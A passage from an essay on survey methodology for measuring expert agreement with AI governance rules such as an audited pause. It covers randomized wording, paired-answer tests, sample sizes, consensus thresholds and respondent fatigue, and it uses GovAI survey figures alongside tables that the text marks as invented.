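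They recommend giving reasons why the carryover should be similar in both orders and reporting how large a difference in carryover would overturn the conclusion. If there were no true fall, a combined fall of 10 points would require δ to be −20, which would mean that people exaggerate the contrast between the versions. People can do this, as in one of the samples in Jordan and colleagues' study, where the effect of the clinic's distance was 77% larger among people who saw both distances.

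For the pause statement, the best plan is to give each expert one randomly chosen version first, then the others. As Liu and Zhang point out, the first answers form a valid randomized experiment whatever happens later. The later answers add precision and show which experts changed their answers between versions.

### Reading paired answers

Even when every expert answers both versions of a question, the two agreement rates aren't enough to show whether agreement holds. If 45 of 50 experts agree with the general statement and 38 with the detailed one, at least two different patterns of individual answers could have produced those totals.

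| | Few people switch | Many people switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree with both | 37 | 33 |
| Agree only with the general statement | 8 | 12 |
| Agree only with the detailed statement | 1 | 5 |
| Agree with neither | 4 | 0 |

In both columns, 90% of the panel accept the general statement and 76% accept the detailed one. In the first panel, 37 of the 45 original supporters (82%) also accept the detailed statement, compared with only 33 of 45 (73%) in the second. The second panel also has five people who accept the detailed statement after finding the general one unacceptable, perhaps because they had imagined something worse.

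The usual test for such data, McNemar's test, counts only the people who changed their answer and compares how many switched in each direction. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would happen about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 5 about 14% of the time. Only the first panel's fall is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

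### How many experts the test needs

For separate random groups, a standard formula gives the number of people needed per version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the agreement rates the team expects for the two versions. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. If the team expects agreement to fall from 90% to 75%, it needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 97 people per group.

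| Agreement falls from 90% to | People needed per version |
| --- | --- |
| 85% | 683 |
| 80% | 196 |
| 75% | 97 |
| 70% | 59 |
| 60% | 29 |
| 50% | 17 |

The numbers climb quickly because the difference is squared. They are also approximate, particularly for the smallest groups.

If GovAI had split its 51 respondents between two versions, each group would have had about 25 people. With groups that small, it could have reliably detected a fall from 90% agreement only if the fall was at least about 32 points, to 58%. Even if all 92 invited experts had replied, the fall would have had to be at least about 23 points. Those 92 people may be most of the field, but surveying everyone removes only the uncertainty about who was left out. Chance would still affect the comparison, because each expert is randomly assigned the version they answer first.

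The full series has seven versions, so detecting a 15-point fall at any one step would require 679 people. It also involves six comparisons between neighbouring versions, each with its own 5% risk of a false alarm. Dividing that risk by six, a common correction, raises the requirement to about 150 people per version, or more than 1,000 in total. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, with 2,778 respondents, was large enough for this, but no panel of specialists in AI governance would be.

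Failing to detect a fall in agreement doesn't show that agreement held. If 23 of 25 experts accept the general statement and 20 of 25 accept the detailed one, the 12-point difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs roughly from a rise of 7 points to a fall of 31. A team that wants to claim agreement held should decide beforehand how large a loss it would tolerate, say 10 points, and make the claim only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss. If agreement with both versions is really 90%, the team needs about 142 people per group for an 80% chance of meeting that standard, which is more than it would need to detect a 15-point fall.

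A team with a small panel can still learn how wording affects agreement by comparing two versions instead of seven and asking everyone both. It can use the whole agreement scale, since someone who moves from "strongly" to "somewhat agree" has reacted to the detail even though the agreement rate doesn't change. It can also collect reasons, which are more informative than a percentage when there are only 20 people. The team could then randomly assign wordings in a larger sample of AI researchers, as long as it doesn't assume that specialists react the same way.

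Losing respondents is a greater risk in a small field. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the expected gains from repeated questions assume the design doesn't reduce the sample. If asking twice halves the standard error, a panel would have to lose three-quarters of its members before the gain in precision disappeared. Selective dropout is a bigger worry. If the experts who find the detailed rule absurd close the survey, the remaining answers will overstate how well agreement holds among experts.

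### Reporting what remains

This is how results from the series might look if 100 experts answered every version. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know | Share of the previous version's supporters who still agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original statement | 92 | 4 | 4 | 0 | – |
| + capability and test | 80 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 85% |
| + who decides | 74 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 90% |
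| + what stops | 72 | 7 | 13 | 8 | 95% |
| + when work may resume | 73 | 7 | 12 | 8 | 97% |
| + cost | 60 | 10 | 22 | 8 | 82% |
| + rivals continue | 38 | 10 | 44 | 8 | 63% |

A fair headline would say that most of these experts support an audited pause, but fewer than half do if competitors carry on. "92% support pausing" and "only 38% support pausing" would both quote the table accurately but mislead readers by leaving out these conditions.

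The last column requires the same people to answer each version of the question. With separate groups, the team can only divide one agreement rate by another, and that ratio doesn't show how many people would switch in each direction. The share who agreed with every version is also worth reporting, because it can be smaller than the share in any single row.

Each row should give the full distribution of answers, with "somewhat" and "strongly" kept apart, because total agreement doesn't show how strongly people agree. In the GovAI survey, for example, total agreement was 86.3% that companies should avoid creating hype and 84.3% that they shouldn't open-source powerful models without showing that doing so is safe.

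| | Avoiding hype | No unsafe open-sourcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly agree | 17 | 29 |
| Somewhat agree | 27 | 14 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 6 | 1 |
| Somewhat disagree | 1 | 6 |
| Strongly disagree | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Interquartile range | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.51 | 1.19 |

The two statements have nearly the same agreement rate and mean, but open-sourcing had far more strong supporters and seven opponents instead of one. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, misses this difference because it is 1 for both. It can take only a few values on a five-point scale, and it is 1 for most of the 50 statements in the survey. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, does show the difference and is more than twice as large for open-sourcing.

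The team also has to define consensus before it sees any answers. In GovAI's data, the number of practices with "consensus" depends heavily on the cut-off.

| Rule for consensus | Practices that meet it, out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| More than 50% agree | 49 |
| At least 70% agree | 45 |
| At least 80% agree | 38 |
| At least 90% agree | 20 |
| More than 50% *strongly* agree | 28 |

None of these rules is uniquely correct. For the pause rule, a workable choice would be to require that at least 75% agree, counting "don't know" answers in the total, and that no more than 10% disagree. The second condition prevents a statement from passing on a large majority when a substantial minority disagrees. In the invented results, the original statement and the version with a defined capability and test would meet this rule. The version that adds the auditor would narrowly fail, with 74% agreement and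 12% disagreement. A team that chose its rule after seeing these results could easily settle on 70% instead.

### Fatigue, dated numbers and arguments over trivia

Detailed questions take longer to read, and tired respondents may stop thinking carefully about their answers. Answering seven versions of a question about each of 50 practices would take hours. A governance survey could instead ask everyone about all 50 general statements and give each person the detailed series for only two of them, much as AI Impacts sends most of its questions to only some respondents.

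*Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026), a preprint based on five surveys with 15,159 respondents, provides some evidence that questions near the end of a survey still yield usable answers. It covers the position of questions but not their length or technical difficulty, so a 99-word rule could still tire respondents on the first page. Presenting only the new sentence at each step, with the rest of the rule still visible for reference, would cut most of the reading.

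The details in a question also go out of date. A capability that sounds alarming when the team writes the question may be ordinary by the time the results come out, and a cost of $1 billion may look trivial or ruinous a few years later. A repeated survey should therefore keep the general statement unchanged to measure trends, but update the detailed ones and disclose the changes. AI Impacts does something similar, keeping nearly all its questions identical but making small edits to task descriptions so that they stay accurate. Questions that describe what a model can do, such as evade shutdown, also stay relevant longer than those that name a benchmark score or an amount of computing power. The finding that support depends on what competitors do could still hold after every number in the question is out of date.

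One objection to specific questions is that experts will reject a rule they basically support over a trivial detail, such as whether the pass mark should be 10 trials or 12. One remedy is to add the answer option "I agree with the approach but not with this number", which separates disagreement with the number from disagreement with the rule. Another is to vary the number at random. If agreement drops sharply between 10 trials and 20, the number isn't trivial. If agreement stays the same, within a margin set in advance, the exact number hardly matters and the team can stop asking about it.

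A team with 50 ideas can also start with short statements, as GovAI did, then write detailed versions only of the ideas that someone intends to turn into rules.
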